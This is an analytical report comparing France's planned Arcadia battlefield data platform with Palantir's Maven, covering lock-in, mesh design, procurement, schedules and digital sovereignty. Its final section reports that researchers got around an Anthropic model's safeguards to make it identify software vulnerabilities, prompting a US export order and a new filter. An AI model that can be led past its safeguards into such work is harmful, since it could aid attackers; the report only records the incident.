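Custom workflows also make it harder to switch platforms. NATO built more than 50 applications in its version of Maven in 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Applications that rely on Maven's objects and links would need to be at least partly rewritten for another platform. Maven complies with NATO standards, which helps with exchanging data but does not make the applications portable.

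Training soldiers on new software is easier than changing how a headquarters works. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes a standard operator course that lasts eight hours, and soldiers could presumably learn a rival's screens about as quickly. But Stanley said that military users take their existing process and "reconstruct it" around the new technology. A new supplier then has to either imitate Maven or persuade them to reorganise again.

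Maven's connections to other systems also create lock-in, especially when Maven makes those systems redundant. The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the US military used to analyse data. Once the old systems are gone, any replacement for Maven must do the work of all of them from its first day, and the customer has nothing to fall back on if the replacement fails.

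A former senior US defence official sees a further risk if Palantir expands Maven beyond sharing intelligence and showing the situation, and makes it the main platform for command and control. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official told DefenseScoop. Still, customers may stay with Maven simply because they prefer it. Probasco, who worries that Maven's new status could stifle innovation, says Maven has grown because "people like it".

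Europe's choice of supplier also depends on what its neighbours use. Adamowski's (2026) *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* reports that Poland signed its own contract for Maven at the end of November 2026. Each ally that does the same adds to the staff trained on Maven and the systems connected to it, and Arcadia must then be able to exchange data with one more army.

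## What Arcadia is and how it is built

Arcadia, which would have to exchange data with these Maven users, is so far a prototype that the French army has tried in exercises in Romania and France. In autumn 2026, companies were competing for the contracts to build the finished platform. Officials and reporters use the name Arcadia for both the prototype and the planned platform, so one article may describe it as a working system and another as a plan.

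### What the armed forces want from it

General Benoît Desmeulles, who commands the French 1st Army Corps, described Arcadia's aim in April 2026 without using that name. He told Ruitenberg (2026), in *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven*, that the armed forces were working on "a sovereign system that will essentially be the equivalent of Maven". He wanted staff to be able to work on the same data from several places at once, and called data the ammunition of the command post.

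The first users were probably the staffs of large army headquarters. General Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, said the army had tried Arcadia in Orion 26, an exercise that ran from October 2025 to April 2026. Ebbutt reports in *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise 'Orion 26'* that the land part of the exercise tested new command technology in the headquarters of the 1st Army Corps and the 1st Division. The finished platform is for the general staff, which also directs the navy and the air force.

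*Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, a French Senate report by Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), groups Arcadia with Maven and Ukraine's Delta as examples of a "kill web". In the older "kill chain", a report passes from a sensor to an analyst, then to a commander and then to a gun crew, and everything stops if one of them is out of contact. In a kill web, any sensor can send data to any headquarters or weapon that needs it. The armed forces ministry wants its own kill web to take in data from every service and every level of command, "but not to excess".

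France does not appear to have published a full list of Arcadia's functions. The best-documented tool connected with it is Berthier, a large language model that the army developed for staff officers and named after Napoleon's chief of staff. According to FIE UNDEF, officers use Berthier to summarise information, find operational data and draft possible courses of action, while commanders make the decisions. Much of the rest has to be inferred from the comparison with Maven, and the senators write only that Arcadia could offer comparable functions.

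### Layers and open interfaces

The ministry seems to intend to buy the platform in parts, since companies can bid for separate "layers". It has not made the division public, as far as one can tell, but the officials' descriptions suggest something like the following:

- servers and radio or cable links in the field
- a data layer, which stores records and converts them to a common form
- AI models, for instance to recognise vehicles in images or to answer questions
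- the maps and planning tools that staff see on their screens

Justel wants an open architecture in which "any manufacturer can plug in" and no company owns the data. He contrasted this with the familiar arrangement in which the army gives a system to one manufacturer and everything must then go through that company.

This kind of openness depends on the interfaces between the layers. Suppose one company's image-recognition model reports each vehicle as a type, a position, a time and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the ministry owns and publishes that format, a second company can offer a model that produces the same four items, and the map software will accept it without changes. But the first model may be right 90 per cent of the time when it gives a score above 0.8, and the second only 70 per cent. If a headquarters automatically shows every vehicle scoring above 0.8, switching models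 would triple the share of false detections, so engineers would have to test the new model and choose a new threshold.

Whether a system is open depends as much on contracts as on code, because a supplier that owns the interface can charge rivals for access or refuse it. The DGA, France's arms procurement agency, has therefore begun a broad review of its contract clauses. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the DGA wants to force suppliers to build open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from the ministry's own AI agency. The review was still new in November 2026, a month after companies had begun to position themselves for Arcadia, so the ministry may have to settle how open systems must be while it is choosing suppliers.

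### A mesh instead of a central server

Arcadia's most distinctive feature is its decentralised design. Justel said all command posts would connect to a mesh network of servers deployed in the field instead of relying on a distant central cloud. The army already has a network of data hubs and is buying more.

Suppose four command posts need the same map. In a central design, each post has one link to a distant server. If an enemy destroys one post, the other three can still use the shared map, but if it destroys the server, all four lose the map and each has only what it had saved.

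In the mesh, every post has its own server with a copy of the map. Five direct links connect them: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A and A–C. B and D have no direct link, so a message between them travels through A or C. If the enemy destroys C, the software sends the message through A, and the three remaining posts still share one map. If the enemy then destroys A, B and D lose contact, but each can continue with its own copy, which was up to date until the link failed. Justel had this in mind when he said the design would "maintain the autonomy of what remains".

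Copies also protect the data. If each post has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the day, so does a report stored at only one post. A report with copies at three posts has a 99.9 per cent chance, because the enemy would have to destroy all three. This assumes the losses are independent, which is optimistic, because an enemy who learns to recognise one French command post by its radio signals can look for the others in the same way.

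However, the posts cannot copy everything. A radio link that carries one megabit per second, for example, could handle a 200-byte update every second for each of about 600 vehicles, but not a single drone video at four megabits per second. The servers would therefore have to share the vehicle tracks and leave most of the video at the post where it first arrived. If the enemy destroyed that post, the video left there would be lost.

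Conflicting decisions are a harder problem than lost video. If B and D are out of contact and both maps show the same rocket battery as free, B might order it to fire at a bridge while D orders it to fire at a radar. Once the link returns, the software can combine the two maps by keeping the newest report on each vehicle, but it cannot take back an order. The designers could prevent this by letting only B command the battery, but then D could not use it while the link is down, even in an emergency. The CAP theorem, a result in computer science, proves that when the network behind any distributed system splits, some users must either wait or risk acting on data that no longer agree. Armies have long handled the problem by putting each unit under one headquarters, and Arcadia's software will need to follow such rules.

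Justel also said that a mesh is "easier to implement", which is true in one respect, because the army can add servers one command post at a time without first building a large data centre. But technicians then have to update and protect many machines, some of them in tents or vehicles that an enemy could capture. The contrast with Maven is also smaller than it sounds, because the operator of a central system can add reserve servers and local copies.

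### Artemis.IA, the predecessor

Arcadia builds on Artemis, an earlier project in which the ministry used AI to process large amounts of defence data. The DGA placed the first study contracts for Artemis in November 2017, to find out whether French companies could build a platform for analysing data from many sources. In July 2022 it awarded the contract for the full version, Artemis.IA, to Athea, a joint venture of the French companies Thales and Atos. Justel's briefing dated the start of Artemis to 2022, which is correct only for full-scale development.

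Almost five years of studies and prototypes separated the two contracts. Palantir began working on Project Maven in 2019, so by the time France ordered its full data platform, Palantir was about three years ahead in applying AI to targeting.

There is little public evidence of what Artemis.IA delivered. Opexnews describes a tool that runs on a military cloud, fits into the "Artemis ecosystem", and handles tasks such as transcribing speech and reading scanned text. This suggests that Artemis became a platform to which developers could add other tools, but it does not show how many people used it or how well it worked.

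It is also unclear how much of it Arcadia reuses. Justel spoke only of building on previous work, which could mean code, connections to existing databases, or what the engineers learned. If Arcadia reuses the connections, the ministry has already done some of the slow work of making old databases readable, but if it draws only on experience, most of that work remains to be done. In either case, a field headquarters needs things that a tool for analysing large stores of data may lack, such as live maps, a way to issue orders, and links that survive an attack.

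### AMIAD and its supercomputer

The AI models in a French command system are likely to depend heavily on AMIAD, the defence ministry's agency for artificial intelligence. Before its creation on 1 May 2024, directorates and staffs ran their own AI projects. AMIAD coordinates these projects, builds AI systems and puts them into service, according to AASSDN's *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*. It had 202 staff in March 2026, including 29 researchers, and expects to have more than 300 by 2027.

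AMIAD's role in Arcadia is less clear. Justel said that the army, the general staff and the ministry's digital commissariat (CND) had been working on alternatives to Maven, and he did not mention AMIAD. But Alain Droniou, AMIAD's deputy director for technology, discussed AI projects including Arcadia with Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*. Most likely, the army and the general staff decide what the system must do and AMIAD supplies or checks some of its AI. AMIAD's SANGRIA unit assesses the risks of algorithms before the ministry builds them into defence systems.

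Military data can also be hard to obtain. The agency told the senators that it still collects much of this data by hand. Staff often carry it on physical storage devices and sometimes have to travel to a unit or a company to fetch it. Training units regularly erase the recordings from their drones after an exercise. A mesh of field servers could help by storing and sharing such data, but only if somebody first connects the drones and writes down what each recording shows.

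AMIAD has a supercomputer for classified work, ASGARD, to train its models. The Ministère des Armées ordered it from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms group Orange, and announced in October 2024 that it would stand at Mont-Valérien, a fort just outside Paris. The ministry said it would be the most powerful classified supercomputer for AI in Europe. The suppliers delivered it in September 2025. ASGARD can train, test and run models on data classified up to "Secret Spécial France", a marking for secrets that France does not share with foreigners.

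Le Gleut and colleagues discuss ASGARD and Arcadia separately and do not connect them, and no official appears to have confirmed that Arcadia's models are trained on ASGARD. AMIAD could well train a model on ASGARD and then copy it to Arcadia's servers in the field, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. In that case, a command post that lost contact with Paris could keep using the model and would miss only later updates.

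### Partners are not yet contractors

Four companies have helped the army develop the prototype: Mistral AI, which makes large language models; Safran.AI, which makes software that recognises objects in images; Thales, a defence electronics group; and the aircraft maker Airbus. They are best described as partners in the trial. The senators call them a "consortium", which suggests a joint contract, but Justel said only that the army was developing the system with them, and Thales was still competing for Arcadia contracts in October.

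Some of them do have other contracts with the state, which are easily mistaken for work on Arcadia.

The ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement in December 2025, and AMIAD manages it. Such an agreement fixes the general terms, and the customer then places orders as needed. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) reports that the agreement covers language models, assistants and document processing for the armed services and for public bodies such as the aerospace research centre ONERA. The ministry has used Mistral's models to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions, among other things. This makes Mistral an obvious candidate to supply Arcadia's language model, but the agreement covers much more than one command system.

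Airbus has a framework contract with the DGA, worth up to €50 million, to add AI to information systems it has already delivered, according to Joint Forces News' *Airbus French Armed Forces AI Integration* (2025). That sum is not a budget for Arcadia. Airbus and Mistral also signed an agreement on 28 May 2026, a week before Justel's briefing, on using AI in Airbus's operations and products, including military ones, according to Airbus (2026).

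| Company | Part in Arcadia | Related state contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Partner in the trial | Three-year framework for generative AI across the ministry |
| Airbus | Partner in the trial | Framework of up to €50 million for AI in its existing systems |
| Thales | Partner in the trial, bidder for the programme | Artemis.IA, through Athea |
| Safran.AI | Partner in the trial | None known for Arcadia |
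| ChapsVision | Rival for the programme | Software for the DGSI intelligence service |
| Systematic | Rival for the programme | None known for Arcadia |

### The competition for the programme

France presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026. The army had by then been using the prototype in exercises for months, although Lausson calls it "future" command software. A week later, Thales was openly campaigning for the contracts. The company had built its own contender in five months and planned to bid on every layer, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). Its rivals include ChapsVision and Systematic, a Danish maker of command software.

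Five months is fast for a defence company and suggests that Thales could reuse a good deal of existing technology, but it does not show that the product is ready for war. A demonstration only has to work with a few chosen data sources and a good connection, while software used in a headquarters has to work with old databases and failing radios. Palantir has had years of daily use in which to find such problems.

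Thales's plan is also an early test of the open architecture. Having one supplier for every layer would make the parts easier to integrate and make clear who was responsible if they failed to work together. But the army would again depend on a single manufacturer, which Justel wanted to avoid. The ministry could reduce this risk by requiring published interfaces, so that another company could later replace one layer even if Thales won them all. The armed forces are reportedly keen to open the programme to more companies.

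Start-ups could compete for individual layers. One such start-up is Comand AI, founded in 2023, whose Prevail software drafts operation plans in minutes. The company says Prevail lets militaries make decisions four times faster. Ruitenberg lists it among the French AI companies active in defence, but there is no sign that it has an Arcadia contract.

The only public indication of the price is La Lettre's description of Arcadia as a "multi-billion-euro" programme. It is unclear how many years this covers, or whether it includes servers and radios as well as software. La Lettre's *Les entreprises du Cercle de l'arbalète se positionnent sur les marchés* (2026) reports that the CND buys about €1.3 billion of goods and services a year. Several billion euros would exceed that, so the sum is presumably spread over a long period. The press estimate does not show that parliament has approved the money.

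France had also hoped for European money, but the European Commission refused to recognise Arcadia as a project of common interest because of the choice of partners. The successful projects bring together about ten manufacturers from several countries, whereas Arcadia seemed too French for the time being, according to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026). Airbus is a European group, but the others in the trial are French. A contract for Systematic would help to answer this objection and might also make the project easier to defend in Berlin.

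### Defence AI as an essential security interest

In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, opened a new AMIAD building at Bruz in Brittany and designated defence AI an essential security interest of France. The ministry must be sovereign in the design and use of its systems and control its dependencies, according to the announcement in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle*.

The phrase has a particular meaning in EU law. Member states must normally open large public contracts to companies from across the Union, and a 2009 directive extends this principle to most defence purchases. But Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state take measures it considers necessary to protect "the essential interests of its security" in connection with arms and other war material. If a contract met this test, France could invite only companies it trusts,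 or choose one without a competition. It could also withhold information whose disclosure would harm its security.

Vautrin's designation does not exempt all military AI from the ordinary rules. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the exception narrowly, and a government must show that each contract requires it. Measures taken under it must not harm competition in products without a specifically military purpose. France could probably make a good case for exempting software that proposes targets. It would have more trouble with a general language model that officials also use to draft contracts, since many companies sell such models to civilian customers.

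The designation gives the ministry a stronger case for keeping American suppliers out of Arcadia, if it wants to, but does not require it to buy French products. During the 2026 update of France's military spending law, members of parliament proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale that would give priority in spending on AI for command to products designed, developed and operated in France or another EU country. Systematic and Thales would qualify equally under that rule.

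## Whether Arcadia can match Maven in time

A law that lets France favour European suppliers does not give its allies a reason to wait for Arcadia. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a French officer, heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for modernising the alliance's forces. His argument for buying American software runs as follows:

1. NATO's need for a battlefield data platform is immediate.
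2. Only a product already in use can meet an immediate need.
3. No European product qualifies.
4. NATO should therefore buy Maven.

If the premises were true in 2025, they justified buying Maven then, but they do not show that NATO should still be using it in 2030. This gap is serious because lock-in could commit NATO to Maven long after the urgency has passed. The argument therefore also needs to show that the danger of waiting outweighs the disadvantages of being tied to Palantir.

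Vandier reportedly also regards control of data as the realistic short-term goal. A country could keep its records on its own servers, in a format it owns, and give Maven copies of those it wants to share. Once a European platform was ready, engineers could load the originals without Palantir's help. This would reduce lock-in but not end it, since Maven's links and workflows would not transfer. Control of data also fits clause (h) of the July declaration, whose stated purpose is data sovereignty.

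### How well the premises hold

French generals agree that the need is urgent, but there is a dispute over whether that urgency requires an American product. General Olivier Coquet, head of the French army's technical section, said in June that he wanted a kill web "as quickly as possible" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness*). At the same briefing, General Philippe de Montenon, the commander of French land forces, said that allies had to get their "combat clouds" to communicate "in the very short term".

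The second premise is weaker than it looks, because even a finished product takes time to install. NATO needed almost 15 months after signing its contract to bring Maven to full technical operational capability. Earlier use by the US military did help, but FIE UNDEF reports that General Justel said NATO's version has different databases and functions from the American one and "certainly not the same performance". Justel was promoting a competitor and gave no figures. If he is right, though, Maven's record in American wars is weaker evidence about NATO's version.

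Whether any European product qualifies depends on what it has to do. NATO bought SitaWare Headquarters, command software from the Danish company Systematic, for its land operations about a year before it bought Maven, according to a company press release, *French 3rd Division Buys Systematic SitaWare Headquarters* (2026). Systematic also says that the French 3rd Division used SitaWare in the NATO exercise Steadfast Dagger 2025, in which it led all the ground forces. NATO bought Maven even though a European command system was already in use, presumably because it wanted things that SitaWare did not offer, such as AI-supported targeting across very large amounts of data. Vandier's third premise is plausible for a product that does everything Maven does, but false for command software in general.

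The premise has also weakened since 2025. In September 2026 Thales announced that HexaForce, an AI-supported command system for headquarters from army corps down to battalion, was available. HexaForce can propose responses to a threat, including strikes by air or land forces, and an operator chooses among them. It is probably Thales's contender for Arcadia. Patrick Moreau, a Thales vice president, described talks with some NATO countries as "quite advanced" in an interview for *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software* (Ruitenberg, 2026).

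Thales and future users set a goal of planning 1,000 target missions a day with HexaForce, ten times as many as before. The goal is close to the American pace on the first day of the war on Iran, but it is a goal for planning, and Thales does not seem to have published a measurement of HexaForce's actual pace. HexaForce also depends on other systems for its sensor data. It is a serious candidate, but a buyer who insists on a long record of use would still choose Maven.

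Britain is further behind, at least in the French view. Colonel Frédéric Vola, a planning officer on the French army staff, said the British had a well-established concept for a similar system but "don't yet have all the technological building blocks".

### The trial in Poland

France planned to give Arcadia its first known trial with allied systems at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), which NATO held in Bydgoszcz, Poland, from 8 to 26 June 2026. Justel announced the trial beforehand. Neither France nor NATO appears to have since published which allied systems Arcadia exchanged data with, what the engineers measured or how well Arcadia performed. Two official accounts of the exercise, NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026) and one by NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), do not mention Arcadia. Neither account reports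 results for any individual system, so the omission is weak evidence about Arcadia's performance.

The general method is better known. *CWIX 2026* (Sommer, 2026) explains how the Swiss delegation connected its systems to those of partner countries and ran prewritten scenarios. In some scenarios, each country simulated its own forces within a shared exercise, while in others one country's simulation supplied data to another's command system. A Swiss project on data security tested at the levels of observation, experimentation and verification.

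A test of Arcadia might therefore have used a simulated tank at a known position. Arcadia would send the report to a Polish command system, and testers would check whether it arrived and whether the Polish map showed a tank in the right place at the right time. If Arcadia marks the report as 70 per cent certain but the Polish software can only show "confirmed" or "unconfirmed", the message arrives but the uncertainty may be lost. NATO Allied Command Transformation similarly distinguishes successful data transmission from interoperability, which requires that the other side can understand the data, trust it and act on it.

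In its summary of the results, NATO says some systems performed exactly as intended and others had integration problems. Without details, we could learn little about Arcadia from either outcome. The exercise is a controlled setting where engineers can "try-fail-fix and try again", so an early failure would not count heavily against Arcadia, and a success at the end would apply only to the corrected version.

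Even a perfect score at CWIX would not rule out frequent failures. The exercise involved more than 600 capabilities and 30,000 tests. If each test connected two capabilities, the average capability took part in about 100. If Arcadia passed all 100 of its tests, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. This figure comes from a common statistical rule, which divides three by the number of tests to give the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a headquarters that exchanged 10,000 messages a day could lose 300 of them.

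This calculation assumes that real use would resemble the tests, but conditions in war would be worse. At Bydgoszcz, eight kilometres of fibre-optic cable and six of copper connected the systems, and specialists from dozens of countries were there to repair them. Defence24, discussing Arcadia's mesh design, points out that the war in Ukraine has shown that connections are fragile and command posts are targets. An interoperability trial does not normally test whether such a mesh would survive weeks of jamming, hacking and missile strikes.

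It also does not show whether the software finds the right targets, because in a simulation the organisers know where every tank is and the enemy has not hidden any of them. Three weeks of testing do not show how exhausted officers will use the system after three months.

The French army's own exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, were probably a better test of how staff work with Arcadia. The army does not seem to have published the results.

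### Which date means what

French officials and news reports have given dates for Arcadia ranging from 2026 to 2029. Most are compatible because they refer to different milestones.

| Date | Who gave it | Most likely milestone |
|---|---|---|
| "Within a few months" of April 2026 | General Desmeulles, 1st Army Corps | An early version that staff can try |
| Mid-2027 | Reuters, on a French plan | A working version |
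| September 2027 | General Desmeulles | Use in exercises |
| End of 2027 at the earliest | Lausson | Entry into service |
| 2029 | Some press reports | Rollout across the forces |

According to Ruitenberg, Desmeulles gave both dates in the same statement and declined to be more specific. His "few months" may refer to a version his own staff could start using. It cannot refer to the first prototype, since the army had already begun trying Arcadia in exercises. If the staff version arrived in 2026, the army would have about a year to improve it before the exercises of September 2027.

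Entry into service normally means that the armed forces accept a system for regular work, which requires trained users, technical support and security approval. The end of 2027 is the earliest date for this, not a forecast. The 2029 date is the least certain, because no official French schedule containing it appears to be public. It most plausibly refers to when many headquarters would have the system, since that takes longer than supplying the first.

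Different parts of Arcadia may also be ready at different times. Coquet described it as a combination of several programmes, including the kill web. The army is building the kill web first around Atlas, its existing artillery system from Thales, and intends to extend it later to "dynamic targeting", which generally means striking targets that appear at short notice. The army could therefore announce that Arcadia is in service while an important part of it still works only for the artillery.

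NATO's experience with Maven suggests that the French schedule is tight. NATO took fifteen months to bring Maven to the stage it reached in June 2026. Companies were still competing for Arcadia contracts in October 2026, less than fifteen months before the end of 2027. France could still put a first version into service on time, because it has a prototype and NATO needed only five months to begin training. But Arcadia is unlikely to match Maven's June 2026 stage by the end of 2027.

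### What would count as a rival

"Matching Maven" can mean at least four things. Equal functions would require Arcadia to do every task that Maven does. Equal scale would require it to serve as many users, with as many sources of data, without slowing down. Equal reliability would require it to be correct and available as often. A system that is available 99 per cent of the time is down for about seven hours in a 30-day month, while one that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes. The lowest standard would require Arcadia only to be good enough for a national headquarters to plan and command its own operations.

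| Standard | Maven | Arcadia | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | NATO's version covers targeting, situational awareness and planning | Language model for staff; kill web still under construction in June 2026 | Arcadia's full list of functions |
| Scale | More than 10,000 users of NATO's version and 100,000 of the American one | Prototype, used in exercises | Arcadia's number of users and data sources |
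| Reliability | Wartime use of the American version | No published trial results | Current error rates and downtime of both systems |
| Enough for a national headquarters | Every US combatant command uses it | Service planned for the end of 2027 at the earliest | Whether staff could run a long operation with Arcadia |

Maven is clearly ahead in scale. It is probably ahead in functions and reliability too, though nobody outside the two programmes can say by how much. Arcadia's mesh might make it more resilient than Maven under attack, but France would have to demonstrate this.

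The lowest standard matters most for France, because its corps headquarters does not need software for 100,000 people. The French army can also keep SitaWare and Atlas for the tasks they already do well and connect them to Arcadia. NATO needs more, because its platform has to serve many headquarters and exchange data with dozens of national systems. A smaller ally might accept fewer functions, but it would want to see another army rely on Arcadia first.

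### How long allies would have to wait

Justel replies that allies chose Maven because they had nothing else. According to Ruitenberg, Justel said European partners keep telling France they have "kind of gone with Maven because there's no choice" and would take a European alternative if one existed. Justel thus largely concedes Vandier's third premise, but unlike Vandier, he treats the lack of a European product as a reason to build one.

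Justel did not name the partners, and their promise does not commit them to spend anything until Arcadia has a price and a delivery date. A spokesman for NATO's military headquarters replied that countries "are free to choose what systems they use". The rules do allow this, but a country that can find only one suitable product has little choice in practice.

Justel's account has some public support from the Netherlands. Rommen reports in *NATO drills* that Derk Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told parliament in June 2026 that a "fully fledged alternative" to Palantir must be available within two years, which would mean by mid-2028. But this is a political deadline, which is poor evidence of how fast engineers can work.

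Germany's digital minister has estimated that European suppliers need two to three years to scale from a product that works for a few customers to one they can deliver and support widely. Counting from mid-2026, they would reach that point between mid-2028 and mid-2029, which fits Arcadia's schedule of a first French version at the end of 2027 and a wider rollout in 2029. The estimate covers European suppliers in general, so it cannot confirm that schedule.

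Artemis went through almost five years of studies and prototypes, which is a reason to doubt that Arcadia can match Maven in time. More encouragingly, Thales built its contender in five months. Writing the software may now be the quicker part of the work, but procurement, security approval and connecting to old systems still take years.

On this evidence, Arcadia could be good enough for some French headquarters in 2028, but it is unlikely to match the scale of NATO's Maven before 2029, and Maven will probably have grown further by then. Allies do not have to choose between the two, since Palantir says it "welcomes the opportunity to integrate with Arcadia", and an army could use Arcadia at home and exchange data with NATO's Maven. But some allies will not wait for Arcadia. Poland signed its contract for Maven in November 2026, when Arcadia was still at least a year from entering service.

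## What sovereignty over military software means

Arcadia will arrive later than Maven and will probably do less at first, so the case for it rests largely on sovereignty. Hardly anyone in the debate opposes sovereignty, and Palantir itself recommends it, but people use the word to mean different things. For instance, a ministry may be sure that no foreigner can read its data and still need a foreign company to fix a fault in the software.

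### Five questions behind one word

For a battlefield data platform, the word covers at least five questions:

1. Who can read the data? Besides the army's own staff, this might include the supplier's engineers, the administrators of a cloud service, or an intelligence agency that can force either of them to help.
2. Whose law reaches the supplier? A government can order companies under its jurisdiction to hand over records or stop serving a customer, whatever their contracts promise.
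3. Who can switch the system off or withhold updates? A cloud service can stop within minutes. A program on the army's own computers keeps running but slowly goes out of date.
4. Who can inspect and change the code? An army without the source code, the form of a program that people can read, has to trust the supplier that there is no hidden way in. It also has to wait for the supplier to connect a new type of drone.
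5. Can the customer replace the system? Lock-in can prevent this even if the customer has every legal right to leave.

A Swiss army report on Palantir found it unclear who would have access to the army's data and warned of greater dependence on an American provider, according to Techdirt's *Palantir Sues Swiss Magazine*. The report also warned that the army might permanently need Palantir's specialists on site, which could "limit the army's ability to act in crisis situations", as quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts*. Palantir replied that there was "no truth to it whatsoever", but it was talking about access to data. Even if Palantir is right about that, the army could still lack specialists in a crisis.

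The company's privacy chief, Courtney Bowman, also said the Swiss authors had relied on a limited set of search-engine results, but gave no evidence for this, according to heise online's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"*. Palantir then sued the magazine Republik, which had published the story, to make it print replies. A Zurich court dismissed 22 of the 23 requests, as Swissinfo's *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine* reports. The case was about the right of reply, so the ruling does not settle whether data could leak.

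Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, says the sovereignty movement began with concerns about where and how data is stored, but its supporters now fear that the United States could cut off critical systems in a political crisis (The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026)). Measures that address concerns about storage, such as a data centre in Frankfurt, may do little to prevent a cutoff.

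### The Franco-German definition of June 2026

In a joint definition published on 17 June 2026, a month before the digital backbone clause, France and Germany describe digital sovereignty as the capability and capacity to "develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies" independently and securely, in order to have "final decision-making authority" over one's own processes and activities. The text from BMDS, the German digital ministry, divides this into six dimensions. The last column of the table matches each dimension to the closest of the five questions.

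| Dimension | Example of what it requires | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to implement and enforce | A supplier whose top holding company is based in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner state | Whose law reaches the supplier? |
| Capability to design, deploy and use technologies | Enough skilled people to buy, develop and run systems | Who can inspect and change the code? |
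| Economic value creation | Research, engineering and jobs in the EU | None |
| Protection of data | Safeguards against cyberattacks and against non-EU laws that apply abroad | Who can read the data? |
| Substitutability and interoperability | Modular design, open interfaces and exit plans | Can the customer replace the system? |
| Infrastructure resilience | Critical systems under domestic control, with several sources of components | Who can switch it off? |

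The third dimension is industrial policy. Software jobs in Paris or Munich may help Europe build better systems later, but they do not protect a headquarters whose current system has just stopped working.

The governments also allow strengths in one dimension to make up for weaknesses in another, "depending on the context". This makes sense for office software, but it could mislead a military buyer. A platform that scores ten out of ten on five dimensions and zero on the sixth, because a foreign minister can switch it off, would still average 8.3. A defence ministry would do better to set a minimum for each dimension. This is consistent with the paper, which calls for stricter requirements where the risk is higher.

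But the paper is not binding, and its disclaimer excludes defence, so it does not supply the definition of "data sovereignty" that clause (h) lacks. It mentions NATO standards and skills in key defence technologies only as examples within a civilian framework.

Borrowing the civilian definition would not settle the argument over Maven. Supporters of Arcadia could cite the test of where the top holding company is based, while supporters of Maven could cite the passage that gives "the highest priority" within collective security systems to the ability to act jointly. Maven's supporters could also argue that the United States is a trusted partner, since the paper sets conditions for such partners, including the rule of law and data protection, but lists no countries.

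### What the CLOUD Act allows

Europeans in this debate cite the CLOUD Act of 2018 more often than any other American law. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to give US investigators emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires providers of communication and remote computing services subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad.

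Investigators still need a legal order. To obtain the contents of messages, they normally need a warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. The Act does not authorise bulk collection, require companies to be able to decrypt their customers' data, or give anyone the power to shut down a service. Providers can challenge orders in court, and the Act gives them a specific ground for doing so in some cases involving countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain.

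The CLOUD Act is also a law for criminal investigations. American intelligence agencies have other powers, chiefly under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and can try to break into foreign systems without any company's help. An exemption from the CLOUD Act would therefore give a defence ministry only limited protection against espionage.

Hosting data in Europe does less than its advocates often suggest. German products keep all their data in Germany or the EU and so avoid access under the CLOUD Act, according to heise online's *Palantir under pressure*. The conclusion may be correct for many German products, but the location of the data is not the reason. What counts is whether a company within reach of American courts controls the data. Three ways of storing the same target list show the difference:

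- An American company stores the list in its Frankfurt data centre and holds the encryption keys. A US court can order the company to hand over a readable copy.
- The company stores the list in the same building, but only the Bundeswehr has the keys. The company can hand over the file, but nobody can read it without the keys.
- The Bundeswehr stores the list on its own servers, to which the company has no access. The company has nothing to hand over.

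The second arrangement works well for storage but less well for a battlefield data platform. Software cannot easily match a radar contact to a drone video while both are encrypted, so it has to decrypt them first. While the data is decrypted, someone who controls the machine might be able to copy it from memory. Some processors can shield part of the memory even from the machine's operator, but the army then has to trust the processor's designer, usually an American company.

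Encryption also does not keep a service running. If the American company closed the Bundeswehr's account, the keys would be useless unless the Bundeswehr had another copy of the data and other software to process it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) similarly argues that hosting in France might give Paris some leverage in talks with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

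### The order of 12 June 2026

The Council, which advises the French government, was responding to an American order from three days earlier. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

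Americans lost access too, although news reports often describe the result as a cut-off of foreign users. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, had gone only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

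The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

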